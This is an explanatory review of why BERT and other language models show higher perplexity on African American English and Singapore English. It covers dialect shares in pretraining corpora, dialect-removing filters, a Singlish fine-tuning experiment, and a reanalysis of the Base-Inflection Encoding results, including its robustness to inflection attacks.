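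If a left-to-right model had learned both varieties perfectly, the rarity of AAVE in its training data would add little to the total surprisal of an AAVE text. If one sentence in a thousand were AAVE, the model would give the text at least a thousandth of the probability that an AAVE-only model gives it, so the total surprisal could rise by at most ln(1,000), or 6.9, however long the text was. On a line of 21 words, that is at most 0.33 per word. If only one sentence in a million were AAVE, the limit would be 13.8, or 0.66 per word.

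BERT's extra surprisal on the CSE posts was 2.48 per word, far above either ceiling. The ceilings aren't exact for masked models, whose scores are not text probabilities, but context on both sides of a masked word should make a dialect easier to recognise. BERT therefore can't have learned CSE well and merely assigned it a low probability. It had not learned the patterns of the posts, whether of the dialect or of a computer-help forum. The AAVE gap of 0.59 per word is small enough for rarity to explain a good part of it.

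A model learns a dialect's patterns only from examples, so both the amount of dialect text in the training data and its share matter.

### What BERT trained on

BERT's pretraining data came from English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, neither of which collects everyday writing. Devlin and colleagues considered it critical to train on whole documents rather than shuffled sentences, to get long continuous passages. That requirement favours encyclopedias and novels over text messages and short posts, where people write in dialect more freely.

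Wikipedia, the much larger source, has a formal house style, and few of its writers are African American. Deas and colleagues, in their work on matched pairs, put the share at well under 1%, compared with 6% for news.

BookCorpus is more likely than Wikipedia to contain AAVE. Tan and colleagues suggest that BERT was exposed to AAVE there because the corpus includes African American fiction, but a novel in that category may be narrated in Standard English, with AAVE only in the dialogue. BookCorpus also contains thousands of duplicate books and represents some genres far more than others, so it is less varied than its 800 million words suggest. There appears to be no published count of the AAVE in it. Training a version of BERT on Wikipedia alone and comparing its AAVE perplexity with the original's would test Tan and colleagues' suggestion.

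### How much AAVE web corpora contain

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much African American English appears in C4, a collection of 365 million web pages that Google used to train T5. The study labelled each page with a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets, using tweet locations and census data on race. The classifier assigned 97.8% of the pages to "White-aligned" English and 0.07% to African American English.

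Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same classifier to 12 open pretraining corpora and counted the documents for which African American English was the likeliest label. For the largest corpora they used samples. These are ten of the results:

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAVE | Example of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | none given |
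| RedPajama | 0.007% | OpenLlama |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | DCLM-Baseline |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% | RoBERTa |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | none given |
| C4 | 0.07% | T5 |
| The Pile | 0.08% | GPT-Neo |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% | Falcon |
| Dolma | 0.12% | OLMo |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | none given |

Because FineWeb-Edu's makers deliberately kept only educational text, the researchers treat it as a baseline and so give 0.007% as the lowest share. The highest share is less certain. The published count for RedPajama-v2 is 684,099 documents in a sample of 176 million, which would be 0.39%, not 0.18%. Even at 0.39%, fewer than one document in 250 would be AAVE. African Americans make up roughly 13% of the US population, though not all speak AAVE.

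These shares allow an estimate of how much AAVE was in BERT's training text. If Wikipedia resembles FineWeb-Edu, its 2.5 billion words include about 22,500 words of AAVE. If BookCorpus had the same share as RedPajama-v2 (0.18%), it would include about 1.4 million, slightly more than the interview sample on which Tan and colleagues tested BERT. These figures are rough because the shares count documents rather than words, and a classifier that gives each document one label would probably miss AAVE dialogue in a novel narrated in Standard English. But the estimate makes it plausible that BERT learned something about AAVE from BookCorpus, as Tan and colleagues suggest, even though AAVE was a tiny part of its training text.

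### How much of it is real AAVE

Much of the text counted in these percentages is not AAVE as people speak or write it. Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to judge a sample from C4. They found features of AAVE in only 23.0% of the documents to which the classifier had given a probability above 90%, compared with 44.7% of those between 50% and 60%. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as "Lil Wayne", which resemble the vocabulary of the tweets used to build the classifier.

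The judges also thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain AAVE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of these, 70% looked machine-written. Others came from companies imitating AAVE in advertising ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or from forum users exaggerating it. Weighted by the number of documents in each probability range, the judgments imply that about 42% of documents of the kind sampled contained AAVE, and that AAVE speakers wrote about half of those. If the same held for every document that the classifier labelled AAVE, C4's AAVE share would fall from 0.07% to about 0.015%.

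Song lyrics also distort the sample of AAVE in pretraining data. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAVE shared a run of at least eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. The true share could be lower, because some matches may be ordinary phrases, or higher, because the collection is incomplete and the method misses lyrics with altered spelling. Many lyrics are real AAVE, but they differ from conversation in rhythm, vocabulary and subject, so a model that learned AAVE mostly from lyrics might still predict an interview badly.

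The judges rated 28.9% of the AAVE texts in C4 as inappropriate for a chatbot to produce and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. These figures are weak because the judges hardly agreed on either question, though they agreed well on whether a text contained AAVE features.

Adding AAVE documents to a corpus might not help a model much with AAVE. More advertising and keyword lists would raise the percentage of AAVE documents, but a smaller amount of ordinary conversation would better prepare a model for interviews like those in CORAAL.

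### Filters that remove dialect

Developers filter web text before training on it, and some of the filtering removes dialect. C4's developers discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of the African American English pages and 6.2% of the White-aligned ones. They also grouped a sample of the discarded pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

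The list also changed the mix of AAVE features in the text. Deas, Vente and colleagues used another classifier to look for 17 grammatical features, and all of them became less frequent after filtering. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. A model trained on the filtered text would have fewer chances to learn this pattern, which is one of the most distinctive in AAVE.

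Newer filters score the whole text instead of looking for single words. Some check that it is English, some check for toxic language, and others measure how closely it resembles sources that developers trust, such as Wikipedia or published books. In the newest, a large language model rates the text's quality. Deas, Vente and colleagues ran 16 filters on equal numbers of AAVE and White-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave the AAVE documents lower scores on average, so they are more likely to discard AAVE. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so filters that favor resemblance to Wikipedia do not always score AAVE lower.

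One weakness of this result is that it comes from documents the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAVE, and in C4 the judges found AAVE in fewer than a third of such documents. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may often have correctly rejected them as keyword lists or machine-written advertising. A further test used better sources of AAVE, which were CORAAL interviews, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the interviews than the tweets or lyrics. But this test compared kinds of AAVE only with each other, so it can't show whether the filters would keep an AAVE interview as readily as a Standard English one.

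BERT's developers used none of these filters, but their choice of sources had a similar effect because an encyclopedia excludes most dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering, because transcripts of natural speech like CORAAL's are rare on the web.

### Singapore English is uncounted

There appear to be no comparable figures for CSE. The classifier used for the AAVE counts has only four categories, African American, Hispanic, White-aligned and "other" English, so it cannot count CSE separately. Its developers originally meant "other" to capture the English of Asian Americans.

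Dodge and colleagues estimated where C4's pages were hosted. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and the Philippines 0.1% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Dodge and colleagues give no figure for Singapore. A server's location is weak evidence of dialect in any case, since Singaporean newspapers and government sites use Standard English.

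Some of C4's other rules probably remove CSE. They drop lines that have no final punctuation mark or fewer than three words, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector considers less than 99% likely to be English. *On Language Models for Creoles* (Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) ran a different detector on the CSE text message "treat him makah lah" ("makah" is a form of the Malay word for "eat"), which gave English a score of 88%. A web page in the same style could fail C4's test, though longer pages usually contain enough ordinary English to pass.

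Public collections of CSE are also small. Apart from forum posts like those Tan and colleagues used, the largest relevant corpus that Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues found contained about 67,000 text messages.

### Training BERT on Singlish text messages

Lent and colleagues changed the training data by continuing to train the pretrained BERT model on 53,006 of those messages, using the usual task of predicting hidden words. They then tested it on 2,790 other messages from the same collection. They measured precision at 1, the percentage of hidden tokens that the model's first guess got right, both overall and for only the words in an online Singlish dictionary. They also measured PLL, which they print as a positive number, so lower is better.

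The experiment compared two sets of training text. One contained only the messages, and the other mixed them with equal numbers of sentences from English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil news, since CSE draws on all four languages.

It also compared two training objectives. Ordinary training minimises the average surprisal over all examples. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) divides the examples into groups and concentrates on whichever group the model predicts worst. Lent and colleagues expected DRO to suit CSE because its speakers mix in words from different languages to different degrees. They grouped the messages by the languages a detector found in them, and also tried random groups and a single group for comparison.

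| Training | Precision at 1 | Precision at 1, dictionary words | PLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond BERT's own | 23.9 | 21.1 | 76.0 |
| Messages and news, ordinary objective | 46.8 | 42.9 | 41.1 |
| Messages only, ordinary objective | 53.8 | 51.3 | 34.2 |
| Messages only, DRO, single group | 45.3 | 43.6 | 66.5 |
| Messages only, DRO, random groups | 45.7 | 42.4 | 64.2 |

Ordinary training on the messages more than doubled the share of correct guesses, both for dictionary words and for words overall. PLL fell 55% from its initial value of 76. The published formula defines PLL as an average per token, but 76 is far too high for that, since even a random guess among 30,000 tokens has a surprisal of only 10.3. The numbers are probably totals per message. If a message averages 15 tokens, surprisal per token fell from about 5.1 to 2.3, and perplexity from about 160 to 10.

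Lent and colleagues describe no change to BERT's vocabulary, and continuing to train an existing model normally leaves its vocabulary as it was. If the vocabulary stayed the same, the tokenizer split "lah" and "makan" the same way before and after training on some 53,000 messages, and the whole improvement came from changes to the model's parameters. This is strong evidence that BERT had difficulty with such text largely because it had seen too few examples. The tokenizer may still have contributed, because a model with whole tokens for CSE words might have improved even more.

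Dialect probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. Lent and colleagues note that the messages are much closer to Standard English than typical examples of CSE and are full of outdated texting abbreviations. BERT had to learn texting conventions as well as CSE, and training on text messages from another country might have brought much of the same gain. The test messages came from the same collection as the training messages, so the two sets probably shared topics and perhaps writers. The experiment also didn't include a Standard English test, so it can't show how much the gap between the dialects narrowed.

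Further training helped RoBERTa much less with Amazon reviews, but RoBERTa had already been trained on a wide range of web text, while BERT's training data probably included very little that resembled a Singaporean text message.

The comparison between the two sets of training text is less informative than it looks. Each model trained for 100,000 steps of 16 examples, or 1.6 million examples in total. That is about 30 passes through the messages alone, but only about six through the mixture, which was five times as large. The mixture model therefore got much less training on CSE. The added sentences also came from news, a very different kind of writing.

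DRO did worse than ordinary training in every version, and Lent and colleagues conclude that CSE may be more uniform than they had assumed. But DRO did worse even with a single group, where the worst group is the whole dataset and DRO should amount to ordinary training. It got 45.3% of guesses right, compared with 53.8% for ordinary training, and its PLL was nearly twice as high. Something else about the DRO setup, perhaps how the software drew its batches, must have lowered the scores, so the experiment is weak evidence about which objective suits a dialect.

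Better prediction of hidden words also did not lead to better results when Lent and colleagues trained the models to label parts of speech in CSE sentences. With ordinary training, the model that had used the mixture labelled 91.24% of words correctly and the one that had used only messages 91.17%, although their precision at predicting hidden words differed by seven points.

### Vocabulary and parameters come from the same text

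Outside such an experiment, the tokenizer and the data are not fully separate causes, because developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the same kind of text they train on. Filtering out AAVE pages therefore keeps words like "tryna" out of the vocabulary and gives the model less training on the pieces those words are split into. Relying on Wikipedia has the same two effects.

The two effects take different amounts of text to undo. By Zipf's law, a rule of thumb, the word at rank r makes up about 0.1/r of a text, so the 30,000th most common word would occur about 11,000 times in BERT's 3.3 billion words. This is only a rough guide, because rare words are usually less frequent than the rule predicts and word pieces also take up places in the vocabulary, but a word probably needs thousands of occurrences to become its own token. Even if BookCorpus contains 1.4 million words of AAVE,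 which is a generous estimate, "tryna" would have to be about one in every 130 of them to occur 11,000 times.

Parameters can improve with much less dialect text, as the 53,006 messages showed, so a moderate increase would improve a model's predictions long before it added many dialect words to the vocabulary. In Wegmann and colleagues' experiment, fitting the tokenizer to Twitter text did not reliably help with dialect grammar.

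## Base-Inflection Encoding and what it does to the gap

Dialect text is scarce, so Tan and colleagues tried to make AAVE and CSE easier for BERT without training it on either. Their method, Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE), separates each inflected word into a base form and a symbol for the inflection before WordPiece splits the text, so "jumped" becomes "jump" plus a past-tense symbol. By their published figures, BITE lowered BERT's perplexity by 29% on AAVE and 43% on CSE. Almost all of that reduction comes from counting the new symbols as words.

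### How BITE rewrites a sentence

BITE has four steps:

1. A pre-tokenizer splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks, as BERT's ordinary tokenizer does.
2. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word with its class and form. Tan and colleagues used the tagger in NLTK, a free software library for processing language. It chooses the best label for each word in turn and does not go back to revise earlier choices.
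3. A program called LemmInflect replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form, using a dictionary and a set of rules. BITE then puts the tagger's label after the base form as a separate symbol. Uninflected words get no symbol, which keeps the text shorter.
4. WordPiece splits the result into tokens. The symbols are new entries in BERT's vocabulary, so they stay whole.

The labels come from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated American English. The most relevant here are VBD for a past-tense verb, VBN for a past participle, VBZ for a present-tense verb with "-s", NN for a singular noun and NNS for a plural one.

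The first version of Tan, Joty and colleagues' *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard English with Base-Inflection Encoding* gives "Jack jumped the hurdles" as an example. The tagger labels "jumped" VBD and "hurdles" NNS. LemmInflect supplies the base forms "jump" and "hurdle", and BITE leaves "Jack" and "the" unchanged. The four words become six items: Jack, jump, VBD, the, hurdle, NNS.

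BITE turns "took", "taking" and "taken" into the same base form, "take". WordPiece only cuts a word into strings of its own letters, so it can't get "take" from "took". Unlike WordPiece, BITE also marks every past tense with the same symbol, whether the verb adds "-ed", adds "-d" or changes its vowel, so BERT doesn't have to learn separately that "danced" and "went" are both in the past.

The original sentence can usually be recovered from the base forms and symbols. The exceptions are words with two forms for one grammatical role, such as "dreamed" and "dreamt". "Was" and "were" should be another case, since the Penn Treebank labels both VBD.

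### What BITE changes in dialect grammar

Assuming the tagger labels every word correctly, the steps above give these results for some typical dialect phrases:

| Standard English | After BITE | Dialect | After BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| we were | we be VBD | we was | we be VBD |
| he goes | he go VBZ | he go | he go |
| have tried it | have try VBN it | have try it | have try it |
| he is nice | he be VBZ nice | he nice | he nice |

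BITE removes the difference completely only in the first row, where "we was" and "we were" become identical, so BERT can no longer score one as less likely than the other.

In the next two rows, the dialect speaker has left out an ending, so the BITE encoding lacks a symbol. Without BITE, BERT predicts "goes" after "he", but the word is "go". With BITE, BERT correctly predicts "go", but it also predicts VBZ next, and in "he go home" the next word is "home". Much of the surprisal may move from the verb to the next word. BITE does nothing about the missing "is" in the last row.

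These forms are also rare in the speech that Tan and colleagues used. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), a linguist marked five AAVE features in 500 turns from CORAAL. Only 31 turns used "is" or "was" where Standard English has another form, and 17 left out the "-s" of a third-person verb. So at most 48 turns, fewer than one in ten, had either form for BITE to work on.

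### Tagging errors

BITE depends on the tagger, and most taggers learn from edited Standard English. NLTK's is 97.2% accurate on text from the *Wall Street Journal*, which is about one error in 36 words. Dacon (2022), in *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis*, ran NLTK on the AAVE sentence "I aint neva did dat befo" ("I have never done that before"). It labelled half of the six words wrongly:

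| Word | NLTK's label | Correct class | What BITE should pass to WordPiece |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | pronoun | pronoun | I |
| aint | present-tense verb | present-tense verb | aint |
| neva | singular noun | adverb | neva |
| did | past-tense verb | past-tense verb | do VBD |
| dat | adjective | pronoun | dat |
| befo | singular noun | adverb | befo |

The errors do no damage here, because singular nouns and plain adjectives have no ending for BITE to remove. But BITE also helps the sentence very little. It rewrites only "did". The Standard version has "done", which becomes "do VBN", so the two versions now share the base form "do" but have different symbols after it. "Neva", "dat" and "befo" reach WordPiece unchanged, and these spellings are probably the hardest part of the sentence for BERT.

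A tagging error does matter when it makes BITE miss an ending. Tan and colleagues found that the tagger labelled "turns" in "it could turns out even better" as a singular noun instead of a verb with "-s". BITE therefore left the word whole, even though it was designed to handle unexpected endings like this one. CSE has similar sentences, such as the forum post "How do time machine works??".

Tagging errors are probably more common in CSE than in AAVE transcripts. NUS's *Tagging Singapore English* (2025) summarizes work in which linguists ran a tagger trained on American English on Singaporean speech and writing. The tagger was 96% accurate on the formal parts and less accurate on private conversations. Loanwords like "kiasu" caused few problems, because a tagger can treat them as ordinary nouns or adjectives. Sentence-final particles and new uses of "got" caused more, because they have grammatical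 roles that Standard English lacks. Tan and colleagues do not report how often their tagger failed on either dialect, but they suggest replacing it with one that handles misspellings better.

### The published result

BITE's symbols were not in BERT's original training data, so BERT had to learn them during further training on Wikipedia and BookCorpus. One copy of BERT trained with BITE and the other with plain WordPiece. Both trained only to predict hidden words, without BERT's other original task of judging whether one sentence follows another. They made one pass through increasingly large samples, up to 5 million examples.

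With little training, the BITE copy had a much higher perplexity on both dialects than the plain copy. As it learned the symbols, its perplexity fell well below the plain copy's. These are the published final figures per word:

| Sample | Plain WordPiece | With BITE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 7.72 | 7.92 | +3% |
| AAVE | 13.92 | 9.84 | −29% |
| CSE | 92.58 | 52.67 | −43% |

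On these figures, AAVE's perplexity falls from 1.8 times that of Standard English to 1.2 times, and CSE's from 12 times to 6.7 times. Tan and colleagues conclude that BITE helps a model generalize to dialects it has not seen. They describe the BITE copy's perplexity on the dialects as 50–65% of the plain copy's, which matches the figure for CSE (57%) but not for AAVE (71%).

### The same results with one word count

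The two columns have different denominators. Tan and colleagues divided the total surprisal by the number of words for plain WordPiece, but by the number of words plus inflection symbols for BITE. For the AAVE sample, this increases the denominator by 15.4%, from 1,144,803 to 1,320,730.

Perplexity per word is

$$\mathrm{pPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\text{total surprisal}}{0.15 \times \text{words}}\right)$$

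where 0.15 is the share of tokens that the procedure hides. A larger word count therefore lowers perplexity even if the predictions don't improve. To put BITE's figure on the original word count, its average surprisal has to go up by the same 15.4%. For AAVE, the logarithm of 9.84 is 2.286, and 2.286 × 1.154 is 2.638. The exponential of 2.638 is 13.99. Plain WordPiece's total gives 13.93 by the same formula, so BITE did not lower the perplexity of the AAVE sample at all.

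For CSE, Tan and colleagues seem to have swapped the two totals in their table, as the plain WordPiece figure suggested earlier. BITE's perplexity provides a second check:

| Total surprisal | Divided by 15% of the words (45.8 million) | Divided by 15% of words plus symbols (about 52 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,910,290 | 89.9 | 52.67 |
| 31,110,740 | 92.58 | 54.0 |

The totals for BITE and plain WordPiece must be swapped in the table, because the published 52.67 for BITE can be reproduced exactly from the smaller total, which is listed under WordPiece. With the totals corrected and the original word count, BITE lowers CSE's perplexity from 92.58 to 89.9, or about 3%. With the totals as printed, BITE would raise it by about 3%.

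The Standard English figure changes most:

| Sample | Symbols per 100 words | Plain WordPiece | BITE, symbols counted as words | BITE, original word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15 | 7.73 | 7.92 | about 10.8 |
| AAVE | 15 | 13.93 | 9.84 | 13.99 |
| CSE | 13 | 92.58 | 52.67 | about 89.9 |

The ratios of AAVE and CSE perplexity to Standard English perplexity still fall, from 1.8 to 1.3 for AAVE and from 12 to 8.3 for CSE. They fall mainly because BERT gets worse at predicting Standard English, where its perplexity rises by 40%. Average surprisal per word rises by about 0.33 on Standard English and by less than 0.01 on AAVE, and falls by 0.03 on CSE. The rise on Standard English accounts for more than nine-tenths of the 0.36 reduction in the gap between CSE and Standard English.

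The published version hides this loss because the extra symbols in the denominator nearly cancel it. If BITE had left the total surprisal of every sample unchanged, the extra symbols alone would have lowered Standard English from 7.73 to about 5.9, AAVE from 13.93 to 9.8 and CSE from 92.58 to 54.0. The AAVE and CSE results match these figures almost exactly, but the Standard English result is much higher, at 7.92.

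Counting the symbols as words also lowers perplexity more for the harder text. Adding 15% to the word count cuts average surprisal by the same proportion in an easy text and a hard one, but this is a larger amount in the hard text, and perplexity grows exponentially with average surprisal. The new count would have reduced the perplexity ratio between CSE and Standard English from 12 to about 9 without any change in BERT's predictions.

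### Which denominator is fairer

Tan and colleagues divide the total surprisal by the number of words fed into WordPiece, which for BITE includes the symbols. They argue that any other denominator would unfairly penalize BITE, which always produces longer sequences. There is some logic in this. BERT has to predict each symbol when it is hidden, so each one adds to the total surprisal and should count in an average per prediction.

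But the same argument applies to word pieces, which the per-word figure does not count. BERT makes two predictions for "jumped" whether WordPiece splits it into "jump" and "##ed" or BITE splits it into "jump" and "VBD", but the word counts once in the first case and twice in the second. The main advantage of a per-word measure is that the word count does not depend on the tokenizer, and BITE's denominator loses that advantage.

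Tan and colleagues support their choice by citing Sabrina Mielke's work on comparing models that divide text differently. *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, the abstract of a talk by Mielke, describes evaluating such models by total bits, the total surprisal of the same text. On that measure, BITE raised the total by about 0.2% for AAVE and 16% for Standard English, and lowered it by 0.6% for CSE.

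Totals from masked models are not true text probabilities, so this comparison isn't perfect either, but it probably favors BITE. When the procedure hides "jump", the symbol VBD usually stays visible and shows that the missing word is a past-tense verb. When it hides VBD, the visible "jump" leaves only a few possible endings. As with "San" and "Francisco", each half makes the other easier to predict, so the sum is lower than the surprisal of "jumped" as a whole. Even with this advantage, BITE's totals for the dialects hardly fell.

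The first version of the paper reported that the BITE copy's perplexity on the dialects was around 50% of the plain copy's. It had no Standard English sample, so readers couldn't compare the gain on the dialects with any loss elsewhere. The final version added that sample, an explanation of the denominator, and the totals needed for the recalculation.

### Why Standard English got worse

BITE may have made the dialects easier to predict, but an equal loss from the unfamiliar format could have hidden the gain. The plain copy had seen Wikipedia and novels, the sources of the Standard English sample, in their ordinary form throughout BERT's pretraining. The BITE copy had much less training on its new format. If that format made all text harder to predict, the dialects should have become harder too, but they did not. Shared base forms may have offset the difficulty. Or the new format may have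 done less harm on the dialects because BERT had never predicted them well. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Training a model with BITE from the beginning would help settle the question. Tan and colleagues point out that BERT's vocabulary was not built for BITE. They also trained an English-to-German translation model from scratch, using byte-pair encoding instead of WordPiece. On ordinary text, adding BITE raised its score from 29.13 to 29.61 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. The model finished learning after 20,000 updates instead of 28,000. BITE did not hurt Standard English in this test, which suggests the loss in BERT may partly reflect the late change of format. But the gain was small, and translation quality is a different measure from perplexity.

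Tan and colleagues also examined vocabularies built with BITE, without training a model on them. A vocabulary of base forms and symbols covered more of their Wikipedia and BookCorpus text than an equally long list of ordinary words, because "jump", "jumps" and "jumped" no longer needed separate entries. The advantage was largest, at 5–7%, for vocabularies of fewer than 10,000 entries, while BERT's has nearly 30,000. Tokenizers built with BITE also needed fewer tokens to encode the 83,118 WordNet words. They kept the base forms of "climbs", "dreaming" and "tumbled" whole, whereas plain byte-pair encoding split all three words in odd places.

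The symbols lengthen texts by less than the number of inflected words would suggest. In the same Wikipedia and BookCorpus text, 17.89% of words are inflected, so one extra symbol for each should lengthen a text by that much. With vocabularies built for BITE, the increase was generally below 13%. The software's instructions, reprinted by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source programs, recommend one-character symbols when building these vocabularies, because the procedure would otherwise treat the letters in "VBD" as ordinary text and waste entries on them.

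### Base forms without the symbols

BITE gives related words a common base form and marks the grammatical role of each inflected word for BERT. Tan and colleagues removed the grammatical marking to see how much each part contributes, and report that both lower perplexity on the dialects.

Lemmatizing alone, which replaces each inflected word with its base form and adds nothing, gives the cleanest comparison. The word count stays the same, so a change in the denominator can't affect surprisal per word. Lemmatizing closed about 11% of the gap between AAVE and Standard English (roughly 0.06 of 0.59 log units per word) and about 4% of the gap for CSE (roughly 0.10 of 2.48). CSE's perplexity would still be about 11 times that of Standard English, compared with 12 times before.

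Even these small gains need caution, because lemmatizing discards information. BERT no longer has to predict whether a verb is "go", "goes" or "went", and text with less detail is easier to predict. A dialect that uses endings differently from Standard English benefits most from dropping them. The 11% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much inflection contributes to the measured AAVE gap, but lemmatizing also removes part of what the speaker said, such as whether an event is in the past.

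### Protection against altered inflections

BITE works much better against deliberate changes to inflections. Before developing BITE, Tan and Joty showed in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* that a program called MORPHEUS could make models such as BERT fail by changing word endings in Standard English text. Tan and colleagues later used MORPHEUS to attack BERT with and without BITE, searching separately for the changes that hurt each version.

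They used two tasks. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage, and some of them have no answer in it. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and has a "matched" test with the same kinds of text as the training data and a "mismatched" one with other kinds. The table gives each score before and after the attack, out of 100:

| Test | Plain WordPiece | BITE | Plain WordPiece, trained on altered text | BITE, one more pass of ordinary training |
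|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions | 74.58 → 61.37 | 74.50 → 71.33 | 79.07 → 72.21 | 75.46 → 72.56 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 72.75 → 59.32 | 72.71 → 69.23 | 74.45 → 68.23 | 73.69 → 70.66 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.44 → 58.70 | 83.01 → 76.11 | 83.86 → 83.87 | 82.21 → 81.05 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 83.59 → 59.75 | 83.50 → 76.64 | 83.86 → 75.77 | 83.36 → 81.04 |

The attack lowered plain BERT's scores by about 13 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 24 or 25 on MultiNLI. With BITE, the scores fell by about 3 and 7 points. BITE lowered scores on unaltered text by at most half a point.

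The third column shows the main alternative, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model for one more pass on the original examples plus copies with altered inflections. Tan and colleagues made four altered copies of each example, so this model had many more training steps than the BITE model in the last column. It did better than BITE on unaltered text. The attack had no effect on it on the matched MultiNLI test but lowered its score by 8 points on the mismatched test. BITE was equally robust on both, probably because it doesn't depend on having seen similar altered sentences in training.

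A direct comparison of the encoded text supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues measured how many tokens stayed the same between the original and attacked versions of each sentence. With BITE, the two versions were 1–2.5% more alike for every kind of tokenizer they tried.

#### With a dummy symbol

To test whether the grammatical information matters, they replaced every inflection symbol with one dummy symbol, which told the model that a word was inflected but not how. Scores before and after the attack were:

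| Test | BITE | BITE with a dummy symbol |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions | 74.50 → 71.33 | 68.85 → 70.68 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 72.71 → 69.23 | 72.90 → 69.29 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.01 → 76.11 | 82.28 → 80.17 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 83.50 → 76.64 | 83.18 → 81.21 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 29.61 → 17.77 | 28.14 → 20.91 |

The dummy symbol gave better protection on MultiNLI and in translation, because the attack can mislead the tagger and the symbol keeps wrong labels from reaching the model. But it lowered translation quality on ordinary text by 1.5 points, since translation depends on whether a verb is in the past tense.

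Tan and colleagues think that question answering also suffers without the grammatical information. They base this on a score of 68.85 for answerable questions. That score is doubtful because the same model scored higher after the attack than before it, although the attack searches for harmful changes. On all questions together, the model also did slightly better than full BITE.

#### Why this does not close the dialect gap

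An attack of this kind changes only inflections, which BITE was designed to handle, and BITE prevented about three-quarters of the damage on SQuAD 2.0 and MultiNLI. It helped much less in translation, where the attack lowered BLEU by about 14 points without BITE and 12 with it. Real dialect text also differs from Standard English in many ways that BITE does not change, including spelling, vocabulary, word order and subject matter. MORPHEUS searches for the changes that most harm a particular model, whereas speakers leave out endings by the rules of their dialect, and the result is often easy to interpret. When Ziems, Chen and colleagues introduced AAVE features one at a time, uninflected verbs turned only 2.9% of RoBERTa's correct answers into wrong ones, far fewer than MORPHEUS did.

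The two experiments also measure different things. The attacks test whether a model trained on a task still answers correctly, while the dialect experiment tests how well BERT predicts hidden words. A model could answer questions in AAVE more accurately with BITE even if its perplexity stayed the same. The question sets that VALUE and Multi-VALUE introduced two years later could be used to test this, since their rules change inflections often enough to give BITE something to correct.

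## Other ways of adapting the input or the training text

BITE changes only inflections. Researchers have also tried rewriting whole sentences into Standard English, training models on altered or simulated dialect text, and adding words to the vocabulary. Most of these experiments measured task accuracy instead of perplexity, and several used no English dialect.

| Method | What it changes | English dialect text in the tests | Compared with Standard English? |
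|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting into Standard English | The text the model reads | AAVE written by speakers, no CSE | Yes |
| Training on altered inflections | The training examples for a task | None, only altered Standard English | No dialect to compare |
| Training on rule-generated dialect | The training examples, or a small module added to the model | Rule-generated AAVE and CSE | Yes |
| Training on misspelled text | The training examples for a task | None, but Swiss German, Neapolitan and others | Yes, with the related standard language |
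| Adding words to the vocabulary | The tokenizer and the model's entries for tokens | None | No |

### Rewriting dialect into Standard English

If a program translates AAVE into Standard English before BERT reads it, the perplexity gap should nearly disappear, because BERT is no longer scored on AAVE. But low perplexity would not show that the translation kept the meaning, so a useful test has to check whether the model gives the right answers.

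*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* reports what happened when chatbots were told to rephrase problems in Standard English before answering. Thirteen AAVE speakers rewrote 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning, and the researchers gave both versions to chatbots from 2024 and earlier. Without the instruction to rephrase, the chatbots solved on average 59.7% of the Standard problems and 52.9% of the AAVE ones. The instruction generally raised scores on both versions, but the AAVE scores with it were still lower than the Standard scores without it. It also made the answers longer, and so more expensive.

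One likely reason is that the model that rewrites the problem is the same one that misread it. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement, not as an instruction to name the function `python_function`. Its rewritten version would probably contain the same mistake.

Newer models may translate better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate AAVE tweets into Standard English. Three native speakers checked the results, which scored 0.95 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Tan and colleagues warned that this metric could pass on a pretrained model's bias.

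Even a careful translation loses some of the original's tone. The human translators for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020) followed instructions to replace "lol" with a phrase such as "That's funny", correct the punctuation and delete emoticons. These changes keep the basic message, but they make the two versions an imperfect matched pair, since some of the difference in perplexity would come from punctuation and emoticons, not dialect.

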